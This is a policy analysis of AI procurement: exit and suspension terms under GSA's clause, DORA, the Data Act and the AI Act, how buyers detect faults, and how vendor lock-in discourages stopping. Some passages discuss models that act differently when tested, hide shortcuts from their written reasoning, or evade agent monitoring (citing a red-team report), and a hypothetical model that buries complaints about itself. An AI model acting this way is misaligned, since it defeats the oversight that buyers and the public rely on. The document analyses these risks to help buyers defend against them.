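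These terms give the city the technical means to stop the system and some of the information it needs to decide whether to. They also cover rights to the data sets and their handover, which helps if the city hires another supplier. But the clauses are attached to a main contract and leave payment and liability to it. If the city presses the stop button in March and its contract runs until December, the model clauses don't settle whether it must pay for the remaining nine months. The city would have to add a term that suspends its fees while a fault is unfixed and eventually lets it terminate.

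### Financial firms must be able to leave

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has regulated how banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU rely on technology suppliers, so these firms can't simply accept a vendor's standard terms. The act defines technology services broadly, as ongoing digital and data services, so a hosted AI model should count.

Article 28(7) requires a firm to make sure that it can terminate its contract in four situations:

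- the supplier significantly breaches the law or the contract;
- the firm's monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter how the service performs, including material changes at the supplier;
- the supplier shows weaknesses in managing its technology risks, particularly in protecting data;
- the contract prevents the financial supervisor from supervising the firm effectively.

Only the first of these situations requires a breach. A bank that finds its supplier's security weak can leave even if the supplier has kept to the contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms mostly required an unfixed breach before a customer could leave, so a bank would have needed an addendum. But DORA doesn't require exit to be free, and a bank still has to negotiate over its remaining commitment.

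Article 30 requires every contract to include termination rights with minimum notice periods, and terms on getting data back in an easily accessible format if the contract ends or the supplier fails. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include a mandatory transition period, during which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves to another supplier or takes the work in-house.

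For those functions, Article 28(8) also requires an exit strategy. The firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives, write a transition plan and test the plan "sufficiently". More detailed rules require a separate exit plan for each such contract, based on plausible scenarios and with a realistic schedule.

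The firm decides which of its functions are critical or important under DORA's definition. A model that screens payments for fraud probably qualifies, because payments could stop without it, while a chatbot that drafts marketing emails surely doesn't. A firm that doesn't want to write an exit plan has a reason to call a function unimportant, much as US agencies can avoid OMB's rule by relabelling a use. But unlike a US agency, the firm has an outside supervisor that can disagree with its classification.

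DORA doesn't define "sufficient" testing, so firms can interpret it very differently. One bank might gather its managers for an afternoon to talk through replacing its fraud-screening vendor, and learn that nobody knows who holds the access keys. Another might send 5 percent of its payments to a second model for a week. Only the trial gives a bank good reason to believe it could leave, because it could expose problems with the replacement, such as blocking twice as many honest customers or failing to handle the volume on a payday.

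Outsiders can't easily tell how many firms have run either kind of test, because DORA doesn't require firms to publish the results. Firms do have to keep a register of their technology contracts for supervisors. For important services, they must record on the register's standard form whether an exit plan exists and whether they have identified an alternative supplier. They don't have to record there whether they have tested the plan, so supervisors have to find that out through inspections or further questions.

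Supervisors can also make buyers stop using a supplier. DORA lets European authorities designate some technology suppliers as critical to the financial system and recommend that they make changes. If a supplier leaves the risks unaddressed, Article 42 allows national supervisors, as a last resort, to require financial firms to suspend their use of its service or terminate their contracts. This could overcome a bank's reluctance to stop while its competitors carry on. It would also make many firms use their exit plans at once, and the alternative suppliers might not have room for all of them.

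### The Data Act's right to switch

The EU's Data Act gives customers of all kinds a right to switch. The switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025 to "data processing services", which broadly means cloud computing and online software. Article 25 sets the timetable that contracts must follow. The contract can require at most two months' notice from the customer. A transition period of up to 30 days follows, during which the provider must keep the service running and give reasonable help. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it.

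If a 30-day transition is technically unfeasible, the provider can extend it to at most seven months, but must justify this within 14 working days of the request. The customer can extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate.

Google Cloud's *EU Data Act* shows how one provider turned these rules into contract terms. Google takes 14 days to process an exit request, then gives the customer 30 days to start the move and another 30 to complete it. The contract ends on the last day of a calendar month, at least 30 days after the customer reports that the move is complete. If a customer files its request on 1 February 2027 and every period runs its full length, the contract ends on 31 May. A customer that only wants its data erased can leave by 17 March.

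Four months is reasonable for a planned move but far too slow for an emergency, although the customer can stop sending requests to a model on the first day and use the four months to recover its data. Under Google's terms, a company that drops one service but keeps another under the same agreement must wait until the whole agreement ends for Google to fully erase its data.

Computer Weekly reported that from 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge customers for switching, including for moving data out. Google already charges nothing for this. Providers may still pass on the cost of transferring data between two services that a customer runs side by side, but Google doesn't charge for those transfers either. Free transfers help a buyer that wants a second system ready in case it has to turn off the first.

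The ban covers charges for switching but not early termination penalties. Article 29 only requires a provider to tell customers about such penalties before they sign. A customer with €6 million left on a spending commitment may therefore pay no switching charges but still be billed for the €6 million. The customer could argue that such a large penalty is a commercial obstacle to switching, which Article 23 prohibits. The provider would reply that it gave a discount in return for the commitment, and that it would make no sense for Article 29 to require disclosure of penalties if they were illegal.

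The Data Act doesn't mention hosted AI models by name, but it probably covers most of them. It applies to services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources, which they can obtain with little effort from the provider. A company that sends requests to a model on the developer's computers uses such a pool, and a chatbot sold to businesses by subscription is ordinary online software. Customers of a hosted model buy answers and don't control the computers that produce them, but this probably doesn't exclude the model, because the same is true of much online software that the Act is plainly meant to cover. The Act exempts trial versions, and it excuses services built mainly for one customer from the ban on switching charges.

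Even where the Act applies, the customer may get less than it needs. It can take its inputs and the service's outputs. The provider can withhold data about the service's internal workings if releasing it would expose trade secrets, and the exportable data excludes anything protected by the provider's intellectual property rights. One of those exceptions would probably cover the weights of a model that the customer paid to train further. The Act requires providers of basic computing infrastructure to help customers get equivalent results from the new service. Providers of online software don't have that duty, so a bank that moves its prompts to another developer's model has to test for itself whether they still work.

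### When the AI Act will require deployers to suspend use

Article 26(5) of the AI Act comes closest in European law to OMB's duty to stop. A deployer of a high-risk AI system must monitor it according to the instructions of the provider, usually the company that developed the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

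High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide on public benefits, with some exceptions. Most ordinary uses of a chatbot are not high-risk. If a company takes a general chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants, the company itself may count as the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. The company would then have a provider's heavier duties, including correcting, disabling or withdrawing a system that doesn't comply.

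The threshold for suspension is fairly low. A deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that use "may" present a risk, even without proof of harm, and it can't wait for the provider to investigate first. But the Act borrows its definition of risk from product safety law, which covers only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. A deployer could argue that a hiring tool with a slightly higher error rate for older applicants stays within that limit.

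In some ways Article 26(5) is stronger than M-25-21. It applies to private companies as well as public bodies, and has no waiver for operations that depend on the system. A company that ignores it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the limit is the lower of the two, and each country decides whether to fine its public authorities. But unlike DORA's rules for banks, Article 26(5) doesn't require a deployer to prepare a fallback. It also doesn't address what the deployer owes the vendor during the suspension.

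The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company could keep an old hiring tool outside the rule for years by not making such changes. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030.

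Once the duty applies, its effect will depend largely on what deployers notice. If a bank's credit model rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group but the bank never compares the groups, it has no obvious reason to suspend the model. The Act requires the bank to monitor the model according to the provider's instructions, but a provider that wants to keep its customers might not write instructions that would prompt this comparison.

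## How a buyer learns that it should stop

GSA's clause lets an agency suspend a language model at any time, but someone at the agency has to suspect a problem first. A buyer sees its own requests and the model's answers. It learns anything else from its vendor, outside evaluators, published incidents, and the staff and members of the public who deal with the results. These sources can reveal that a model has become less accurate, but they are much less likely to reveal misbehavior that is rare or occurs only in settings the buyer never tests.

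### The buyer's own checks

The simplest check is to have people redo a random sample of the model's work. This catches common errors, such as misreading a new form. It can also show that the model treats one group worse than another, if the sample includes enough cases from each.

A buyer can also keep a file of past cases with known answers, send them to the model every week and count the mistakes. If the vendor changes the model without telling anyone, the number of mistakes may rise within days. The buyer can use the same file to test a replacement. Zava suggests comparing failed tasks, delays and the cost of each completed task as well as the answers.

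The buyer should keep these cases somewhere the vendor can't shut down. OpenAI gave almost six months' notice that it would close Evals, its tool for testing models, on 30 November 2026. Customers who had built their tests there had to move them just as they were choosing replacements for GPT-5 and o3.

Rare failures are harder to find. If a model does something harmful in one request out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 cases has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one failure. The buyer would need about 30,000 cases for a 95 percent chance. A hospital that sends 100,000 requests a month would have about ten of these failures a month in ordinary use, but somebody would have to recognise them.

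That arithmetic assumes the failures occur at random. A misaligned model might behave well on every test and badly only in certain conditions, for example when it has access to passwords or is doing a long task with nobody watching. According to Alston & Bird's summary, a commenter told GSA that models may recognise a test and give the answers the evaluator expects. If so, a buyer could learn as little from 30,000 test cases as from 1,000.

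### What GSA's clause makes a vendor report

Under the final clause, the contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that does one of the following, according to Will:

- materially increases bias in the model's output;
- decreases its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints;
- degrades its performance or the truthfulness of its output.

The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. Zava pointed out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice isn't advance warning. If a developer updates a model on 1 March and the contractor discovers on 20 March that the update weakened its safeguards, the contractor has until 27 March to tell the agency. By then the agency will have used the model with weaker safeguards for almost four weeks. Vendors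 told GSA that even the seven-day notice was commercially impracticable, but GSA kept it.

The duty also applies only when something changes. Suppose a developer discovers that a model it has sold for a year has always behaved badly in some rare situation. The model hasn't changed, so a contractor could argue that it has nothing to report. A separate term requires notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, but an old fault in a model doesn't necessarily violate the clause. One commenter on the June draft wanted incident reports to cover behaviour that a model initiates itself, which would have come closer to covering such faults.

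Besides receiving notices, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factor it chooses. It can test the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. This matters because an integrator adds its own instructions, documents and filters, which may cause a model that otherwise does well to perform badly.

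The June draft let the government use undisclosed benchmarks. Vendors objected that they could be suspended over a test they had never seen. But secrecy also keeps vendors from tuning a model to pass the test.

The clause also requires the contractor to give the agency a summary of the system's intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved and the choices it made between models, so far as the system performs and records these things. This could show an agency that an assistant opened a file it had no reason to open. But the clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". One commenter thought summaries could create a false sense of security and preferred access to the full reasoning traces.

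Before a contractor replaces or discontinues a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days if the successor is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. An integrator that doesn't control the retirement date only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. If a developer withdraws a preview model on two weeks' notice, the agency might not find out until one week before the model is withdrawn.

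### What ordinary customers hear

The large vendors promise to notify customers before they retire a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and customers can't count on more. Customers using Claude Opus 3 had more than six months' notice in 2025, but every retirement Anthropic announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days.

| Vendor | Notice before a model retires | Who hears directly | What happens on the day |
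|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, sometimes two weeks for previews; less if safety requires | Active users, by email | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Active users of Anthropic's own Claude API, by email; users of cloud platforms must check the dates | Requests fail |
| Microsoft, Azure Government | At least 60 days | Azure Government customers | Standard deployments switch to a newer model; customers with reserved capacity must move themselves |

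An automatic switch keeps the service running, but a customer who misses the email starts using a different model without deciding to. When Microsoft retired one version of GPT-4o on Azure in March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-4.1 where a matching offering existed. Microsoft says an upgrade can happen before the new version is separately available in the customer's region, so the customer may be unable to test it there first. Google Cloud offers model names that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. A buyer that wants to know which model it is using needs to choose a fixed version instead.

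These notices help a customer plan for a model's withdrawal, but they don't cover whether the model is safe to use in the meantime. They don't commit the vendor to reporting, as GSA's clause requires, that a model has become less truthful or that its safeguards have weakened. A private buyer that wants such a report has to negotiate for it.

### What developers and evaluators find first

Developers usually learn about misaligned behaviour before their customers do, because they see it in training and internal tests. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, at least six weeks after the pause began.

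Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model mentioned fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A customer who looked for cheating by reading the model's reasoning would have thought that cheating was declining.

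Both accounts are public documents, so a customer learns of them only if someone there follows the companies' publications or the news. Even GSA's clause probably wouldn't have required a notice in either case, because it covers the system the agency bought and not a developer's research models. Published incidents can alert a buyer to behaviour that its own tests would never provoke, but they often don't show whether the buyer's own model has the same fault.

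Outside evaluators now see some of what developers see. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

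METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) shows what such access can uncover. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR published the report on 22 October, and it describes the system as it was three months earlier.

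No buyer could have found those gaps by testing the product. An agency with all the rights in GSA's clause can test the system it bought and read a summary of its actions, while an ordinary customer has only its own tests and the public documents. Neither can influence what evaluators examine or when they publish. A large buyer could ask its vendor to send it each evaluator's report the day it is published and to say which of the buyer's models the findings concern. The vendor would probably resist sharing the redacted passages, since some may describe weaknesses an attacker could use.

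### Reports from staff and the people affected

Staff who use a system every day may notice a change before any test detects it. A caseworker might see that summaries have started to leave out dates, even though the software reports no errors. But staff can only catch faults in the output they compare with the original documents, and they may keep quiet about a fault if reporting it means doing the work by hand again.

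The people a system makes decisions about know facts about their own cases that neither the staff nor the vendor can see. If the office treats a woman's honest claim as fraudulent, she knows it is wrong, but she can't tell whether hundreds of others had the same experience, and she may not know that a model was involved. The buyer has to collect and compare the complaints, which is easier if it records which ones concern decisions where it used AI.

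A developer's employees may know more than anyone else about a fault it has not disclosed. They can speak to the press or a regulator, but confidentiality agreements may discourage them, and a buyer would have trouble checking an anonymous account.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Warnings tend to arrive when a buyer is busy, and an office with a backlog can nearly always find a reason to wait for more evidence. It can make waiting harder by writing down beforehand which events will make it act, what it will do and who is responsible. For example:

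- If errors in the weekly sample pass a limit, the manager suspends the model while staff check a second sample.
- If the vendor replaces the model without the notice it promised, the office suspends it until the new one passes the office's own tests.
- If the developer, an evaluator or a regulator reports a serious fault, the technology team lists every use of that model within a day and suspends those where the fault could do harm.

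A missed notice is a useful trigger for suspending a model because the office doesn't have to prove that the model got worse. To spot one, the office has to know which models it uses and check their dates itself. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by access key and model, and OpenAI includes shutdown dates in the model list that a customer's software can read. Sometimes the vendor was only late with an email about a harmless update, so an office that can't do without the model for a few days might keep using it and have staff check every output.

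Choosing a limit in advance also gives a US agency a figure for when to stop, which OMB's requirement to stop doesn't provide. The office that wants to keep the system could still pick a generous limit or define errors narrowly, so someone outside that office should approve the limit and the definition, and draw the sample.

### A worked example

Suppose a pensions office receives 10,000 letters a week and uses a language model to mark the urgent ones. The model normally gets 4 percent wrong. Every week, staff reread 200 letters chosen at random and find about eight mistakes, though the number varies by chance. The office wants to set a limit on the weekly count of mistakes so that it can detect if the error rate doubles to 8 percent.

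| Suspend if the sample contains | False alarms per year while the model works normally | Chance of an alarm in the first week after errors double |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more mistakes | 5.6 | 88% |
| 15 or more mistakes | 0.8 | 64% |
| 18 or more mistakes | 0.06 | 34% |

During a suspension, staff read all the post themselves. If a second check takes two working days and each letter takes two minutes, a false alarm takes up about 133 hours of staff time. False alarms would take up roughly 745 hours a year with a limit of 12 and about 106 with a limit of 15. With the higher limit, a real doubling of errors might go unnoticed for longer, and each extra week means another 400 misfiled letters. But the office would still have about a 95 percent chance of an alarm within three weeks. A limit of 15 seems sensible unless a misfiled letter can do serious harm.

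The limit works poorly for detecting a fault that affects few people. Suppose 2 percent of the letters are in Spanish, and after an update the model gets half of those wrong. The overall error rate would rise only to 4.9 percent. The sample would then have a 7 percent chance of setting off the alarm each week, so the fault would last about 14 weeks on average, and the model would misfile 100 Spanish letters each week. If staff also reread 50 Spanish letters a week, they would find about 25 mistakes in the first batch instead of the usual two.

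Now suppose the model also marks as routine any letter complaining about how it sorts the mail, and two such letters arrive each week. The random sample would include one of them about every 25 weeks, and staff would probably count it as an ordinary mistake. The people who wrote the letters could warn the office, but the model has put their letters at the bottom of the pile. The office needs a complaints phone line or address that bypasses the model.

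## How vendor lock-in weakens the power to stop

A pensions office that has promised to suspend its model after 15 mistakes in a weekly sample can still change its mind when the count reaches 15. It might raise the limit to 18, or keep ordering new samples. It will be most tempted to do so when stopping is expensive, and stopping usually gets more expensive the longer an office has used a model.

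### Switching costs

A switching cost is anything a buyer loses or pays by moving from one system to another, including any service it goes without during the move. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the economic research on these costs. When products are incompatible, switching costs bind customers to their early choices and give vendors power over existing customers. Vendors therefore compete for new customers with introductory offers and expect to earn the money back later.

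If vendors compete hard enough at the start, the initial discount may be worth as much as the later overcharging, so lock-in doesn't necessarily cost the buyer money. But a discount is poor compensation for losing the ability to stop. A cheap first year helps a benefits office's own budget, but claimants bear most of the harm if the office later keeps a faulty model because it can't afford to leave.

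Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's *Information Rules* (1999) lists common sources of switching costs, such as long contracts, training on one brand and data stored in one vendor's format. In their account, a customer becomes locked in by picking a product, trying it on attractive terms, then building habits and buying equipment that only work with it. They advised counting the new supplier's costs as well as the customer's, since a rival may offer to pay for the move. An AI vendor might well send engineers to rewrite a large bank's instructions for free, but it probably wouldn't for a small charity.

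Most of this research concerns customers who leave for a cheaper or better product. They can choose when to switch and keep the old system running until the new one works. A buyer that thinks its system is doing harm can't wait that long, so it also has to manage without either system for weeks or months.

### What makes an AI system hard to leave

A buyer's prompts, the instructions it gives a model, often contain months of small corrections. An office might have added a line telling the model to look for the claim date on page three because the model kept missing it. A different model may make different mistakes and may misread the corrections. *PromptBridge* (2025), a paper on moving prompts between language models, found that a prompt written for one model often does substantially worse on a second model than a prompt written for the second. It also offered an automated way to translate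 prompts using a small set of practice tasks, so the problem is partly solvable. Misner (2026), in *Your AI Vendor Could Disappear Tomorrow. Is Your Team Ready?*, argued that US agencies and contractors struggled to drop Claude that spring because they had built their work around its quirks.

Buyers easily underestimate how much work it takes to switch models, because the new model will produce plausible answers on the first day. An office can find out how good those answers are only by testing the model on old cases, and it may not have kept any.

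Data can also lock a buyer in. A vendor can usually export a customer's documents, but an assistant accumulates notes on how each person works, saved instructions and automated sequences of tasks, which may not transfer to another vendor's system. InnovateUS's *How Governments Are Buying AI Now*, a course for public servants, lists "non-portable agents, memory, and workflows" among the risks of buying AI. A buyer that paid for extra training on a closed model can't take that training to another vendor either.

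A federal agency also has to authorise the replacement, although it can reuse much of the evidence if the product has been through FedRAMP, the government's shared security review for cloud products. If authorisation takes four months, the agency will go at least four months without a replacement, however fast its engineers work. It can avoid this delay cheaply by authorising a second system before it needs one.

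Vendors often sell AI together with other products. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google's OneGov deal with GSA combined its Gemini models with a 20 percent discount on its cloud services. If a discount like that depends on keeping the whole package, a buyer that drops the AI will pay more for data storage. Bundling also affects who decides, because the team that distrusts the AI assistant in an office suite rarely controls the contract for email and documents.

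Agents, which are models that take actions in other software, are harder to remove than chatbots. Each connection to another system needs an account, permissions and rules about what the agent may do, and the buyer has to set these up again for a replacement. Turning off an agent may also leave work half done. If a purchasing department turns off an agent with 300 orders in progress, someone has to find out which suppliers it has already paid.

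Finally, staff stop doing the work by hand. Reading all of the pensions office's post would take about 333 hours a week, the work of roughly nine full-time staff. If the office has moved those nine people to other jobs, it has to borrow or hire replacements and teach them which letters are urgent. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compared AI to the earlier contracting-out of government work, which replaced public employees with private ones. AI can replace both with privately developed systems. A government that ends a consulting contract can at least try to hire the consultants, but if an AI system did the work, there may be no one to hire.

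### How sure a buyer must be before it stops

A simple model shows how these costs affect the decision. A buyer that weighs costs against benefits stops using a system when

p × H > S + v × m + R

where

- p is the probability that the system is harmful;
- H is the harm the buyer avoids by stopping, if the system is harmful;
- S is the cost of migrating to another system;
- v is what the service is worth to the buyer each month, after subtracting its price;
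- m is the number of months without a replacement;
- R is the total of the payments still owed to the old vendor.

R is a cost of leaving even though the buyer owes the money either way. A buyer that leaves no longer gets a service in return for that money, and soon has to pay a new vendor as well.

Suppose, for illustration, that H is $100 million, S is $2 million, v is $1 million a month, m is six months and R is $4 million. Stopping then costs $12 million, so the buyer stops once it thinks the system has more than a 12 percent chance of being harmful.

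| What the buyer has arranged | Migration (S) | Lost service (v × m) | Payments owed (R) | Stops when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2m | $6m | $4m | 12% |
| A right to end payments | $2m | $6m | $0 | 8% |
| A replacement ready in half a month | $2m | $0.5m | $4m | 6.5% |
| Both | $2m | $0.5m | $0 | 2.5% |

These differences matter because early evidence of a serious fault is usually weak. After a worrying report from an outside evaluator, a buyer might think there is a 5 percent chance that its system is harmful. At that estimate, the buyer with both arrangements would stop using the system, while the other three would keep using theirs and wait for more evidence.

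The model optimistically assumes that the buyer counts all of the harm, much of which may fall on claimants, patients or the public. If a buyer with no arrangements counted only $10 million of the $100 million, it wouldn't stop even if it were certain that the system was harmful, because leaving would cost it $12 million. With both arrangements, it would stop at a 25 percent probability that the system was harmful. Lowering the cost of leaving therefore makes the most difference when the buyer has the least reason of its own to care about the harm.

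A buyer can also pause the system before deciding whether to stop using it for good. If the $4 million is paid in eight monthly installments of $500,000, and a half-month check is enough to settle whether the system is harmful, the pause costs $750,000 in lost service and fees. The buyer pays the remaining $11.25 million only if the check confirms the fault. Pausing is then better than carrying on as usual once the probability that the system is harmful exceeds about 0.8 percent, even for the buyer with no other arrangements. This depends heavily on the check, because if the fault appears only in conditions that nobody thinks to test, the buyer will know no more after two weeks and will face the same 12 percent threshold as before.

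Keeping a replacement ready also costs money. In the example, it saves $5.5 million each time the buyer leaves a vendor. If it costs $600,000 a year, it pays for itself only if the buyer expects to leave more often than about once every nine years. A finance director who has never had to leave a vendor may reasonably see the expense as waste. The calculation leaves out the benefit of being able to act on a 5 percent suspicion, because most of that benefit goes to people outside the organisation.

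### How often customers switch

The best figures on switching come from cloud computing, a market in which UK customers spent £10.5 billion in 2024. In its final decision, the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) reported that fewer than 1 percent of customers change provider each year. Using several providers at once is more common, especially among large customers, but even they mostly spend their money with one.

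The CMA found that customers face barriers to switching and that many think moving isn't worth it, though a low switching rate alone doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers stay too. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out, which most affect small customers and those that store a lot of data. Their services differ in features and interfaces, and a customer's staff may know only one provider's. Microsoft also made some of its widely used software more expensive or less useful on rival clouds. In the US, GAO reported in November 2024 that officials at five of six agencies it examined had similar trouble with restrictive software licences, which raised their costs or limited their choice of cloud provider.

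The CMA did not think committed spending agreements in their current form harmed competition, because rival providers can profitably compete against them. But even in a perfectly competitive market, a customer still has to take into account any money left on its commitment when it considers stopping.

The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the regulator prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon had "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose specific rules on them. According to the law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*, the CMA held off after both companies agreed to act on egress fees and interoperability for UK customers. Lower fees will help a customer that wants to keep a second system ready, but the customer will still have to retrain its staff.

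Customers probably change language models much more often than they change clouds. A company that sends text to a model and saves the answers stores little with the vendor, and developers retire old models so often that customers have to get used to replacing them. The cloud figures are a better guide to buyers that get their models through their cloud provider and keep their data, security settings and staff accounts there too. The CMA found in 2025 that AI had only a limited influence on customers' choice of cloud provider, but expected that influence to grow.

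### OneGov's $1 deals

GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to standardise the government's technology purchases, and the programme has since grown to include nearly two dozen companies, according to MeriTalk. Its AI offers began that August. An agency could get Gemini for 47 cents, alongside the $1 deals for ChatGPT and Claude.

These are introductory offers of the kind Farrell and Klemperer described, at close to the lowest possible price. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). GSA hasn't said how many of them use the tools every day. It has defended the offers as a way for agencies to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. This is useful because an agency that tries three chatbots for a few dollars can make a better choice than one that relies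 on sales presentations.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, warned in a March 2026 paper that the low price hid later costs. Federal purchasing rules already caution agencies about vendors that bid below cost to win a contract and recover the money afterwards. Tillipman was more worried about habit than about technical lock-in, which she didn't think the deals had necessarily created. She told a webinar in August that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account with her projects in it. She advised agencies to negotiate good terms before the promotional year ended and "build the capacity to walk away".

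Habit can also undermine a decision to stop. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved. If an agency turns off a popular assistant without replacing it, some staff may keep using it through personal accounts, where the agency can't monitor what they do.

GSA made no secret that the prices would rise. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs its Office of IT Products, said in August that they would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). She added that some agencies had used the offers to negotiate contracts of their own. The three deals then ended differently:

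| Product | Promotional price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency, to the end of September 2026 | 50% off usage until the end of 2028, with no minimum spending |
| Claude | $1, extended by a month to the end of October | 40% off usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions, the later one to 28 February 2027 |

OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Even so, an agency that paid $1 for a year now pays for all the computing its staff use. If 10,000 employees each used $10 of discounted computing a month, a hypothetical but modest amount, the agency would pay $1.2 million a year.

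In some respects the new terms make it easier to stop. GSA (2026) said that the OpenAI deal had no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment, so agencies pay only for what they use. In the model above, R is zero. A higher price also gives agencies more reason to ask whether they need the service. But bills are harder to predict, according to the analyst firm Gartner, cited in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

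The discounts suggest that vendors still felt some competition. A vendor that was sure its customers couldn't leave would have little reason to offer them half price for 27 months. But the discount is from a list price that the vendor may be able to change, and it may just extend the introductory period at a higher price. Once the OpenAI deal ends, it will be easier to judge how much bargaining power agencies have lost.

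Usage pricing doesn't reduce the other obstacles to leaving a vendor, as the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) showed in October. HHS had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. With the $1 deal about to expire, it announced that it would make an award to Anthropic without competition to keep the service running, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). HHS argued in its notice that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls.

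Tillipman read the notice as an apparent admission of dependence. She pointed out that HHS had described fairly general chatbot services, and said that wanting to avoid the trouble of switching is "not a normal justification" for skipping a competition. In HHS's defence, the award was meant to be limited and temporary, and the department planned to hold a competition for contracts with several vendors. Taking a tool away from every employee only to bring it back a few months later would have been disruptive.

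Still, HHS had known for ten months that the offer was temporary, and several vendors sold products that do most of what it listed. A department that finds it too disruptive to leave a general chatbot on a date it knew in advance will probably find it harder to leave one suddenly over an unproven suspicion.

### Ways to make leaving cheaper

The most obvious remedy for lock-in is to buy from more than one vendor. The technology industry association NetChoice (2025) proposed requiring agencies to use several software vendors, even if some get only a small share of the work. An agency that sends 10 percent of its requests to a second vendor already has accounts with that vendor, security approval and some staff who know the product. But it may lose a volume discount, and it has to maintain two sets of prompts.

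The small share of work given to a second vendor has to include important tasks. If that vendor only drafts newsletters, nobody will know whether its model can sort urgent claims. The vendor also needs enough capacity to handle ten times as many requests if the buyer suddenly stops using the main system. The buyer should also check which model each product runs on, because products from different companies may call the same developer's model, and a fault in that model would affect them both.

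Buyers can also put a layer of software between their systems and the models, so that staff can change the model in one place. The Center for Procurement Advocacy recommended something close to this in a paper described in Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026). Agencies would apply common security and service terms across many models and keep their data and workloads portable. A software layer would make changing models less work, although the prompts would still need testing. It would also make the agency dependent on the layer's supplier. If that supplier fails or raises its prices, the agency has to reconnect everything at once.

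Open-weight models protect a buyer against a vendor that raises prices, retires a model or goes out of business. They give much less protection against a fault in the model, because the buyer's own copy has the same fault. A buyer that uses a closed model could keep an open-weight one as a fallback, but would need computers and people to run it. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones. That gap may hardly matter for sorting letters, but a fallback that writes worse code could slow a software team considerably.

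Portability terms in a contract help buyers move their data. OMB's purchasing memorandum M-25-22 directs agencies to negotiate these terms, and the EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a legal right to some of them. GSA's first draft of its AI clause was among the most ambitious attempts to write such terms, and an analysis in Lawfare called some of its requirements overdue and others "wildly inconsistent with commercial buying practices". But a contract can't make one model respond to prompts in the same way as another, or bring back the clerks who used to do the work.

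Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026), a checklist for public buyers, warns against contracts of five years or more with no way out, renewal deadlines buried in the small print, and one-time training that makes no provision for staff turnover. It recommends a short first term, with renewal depending on results. A short term reduces the payments owed and forces the buyer to reconsider the system regularly. HHS's experience suggests that a deadline achieves little unless the buyer has an alternative ready by then.

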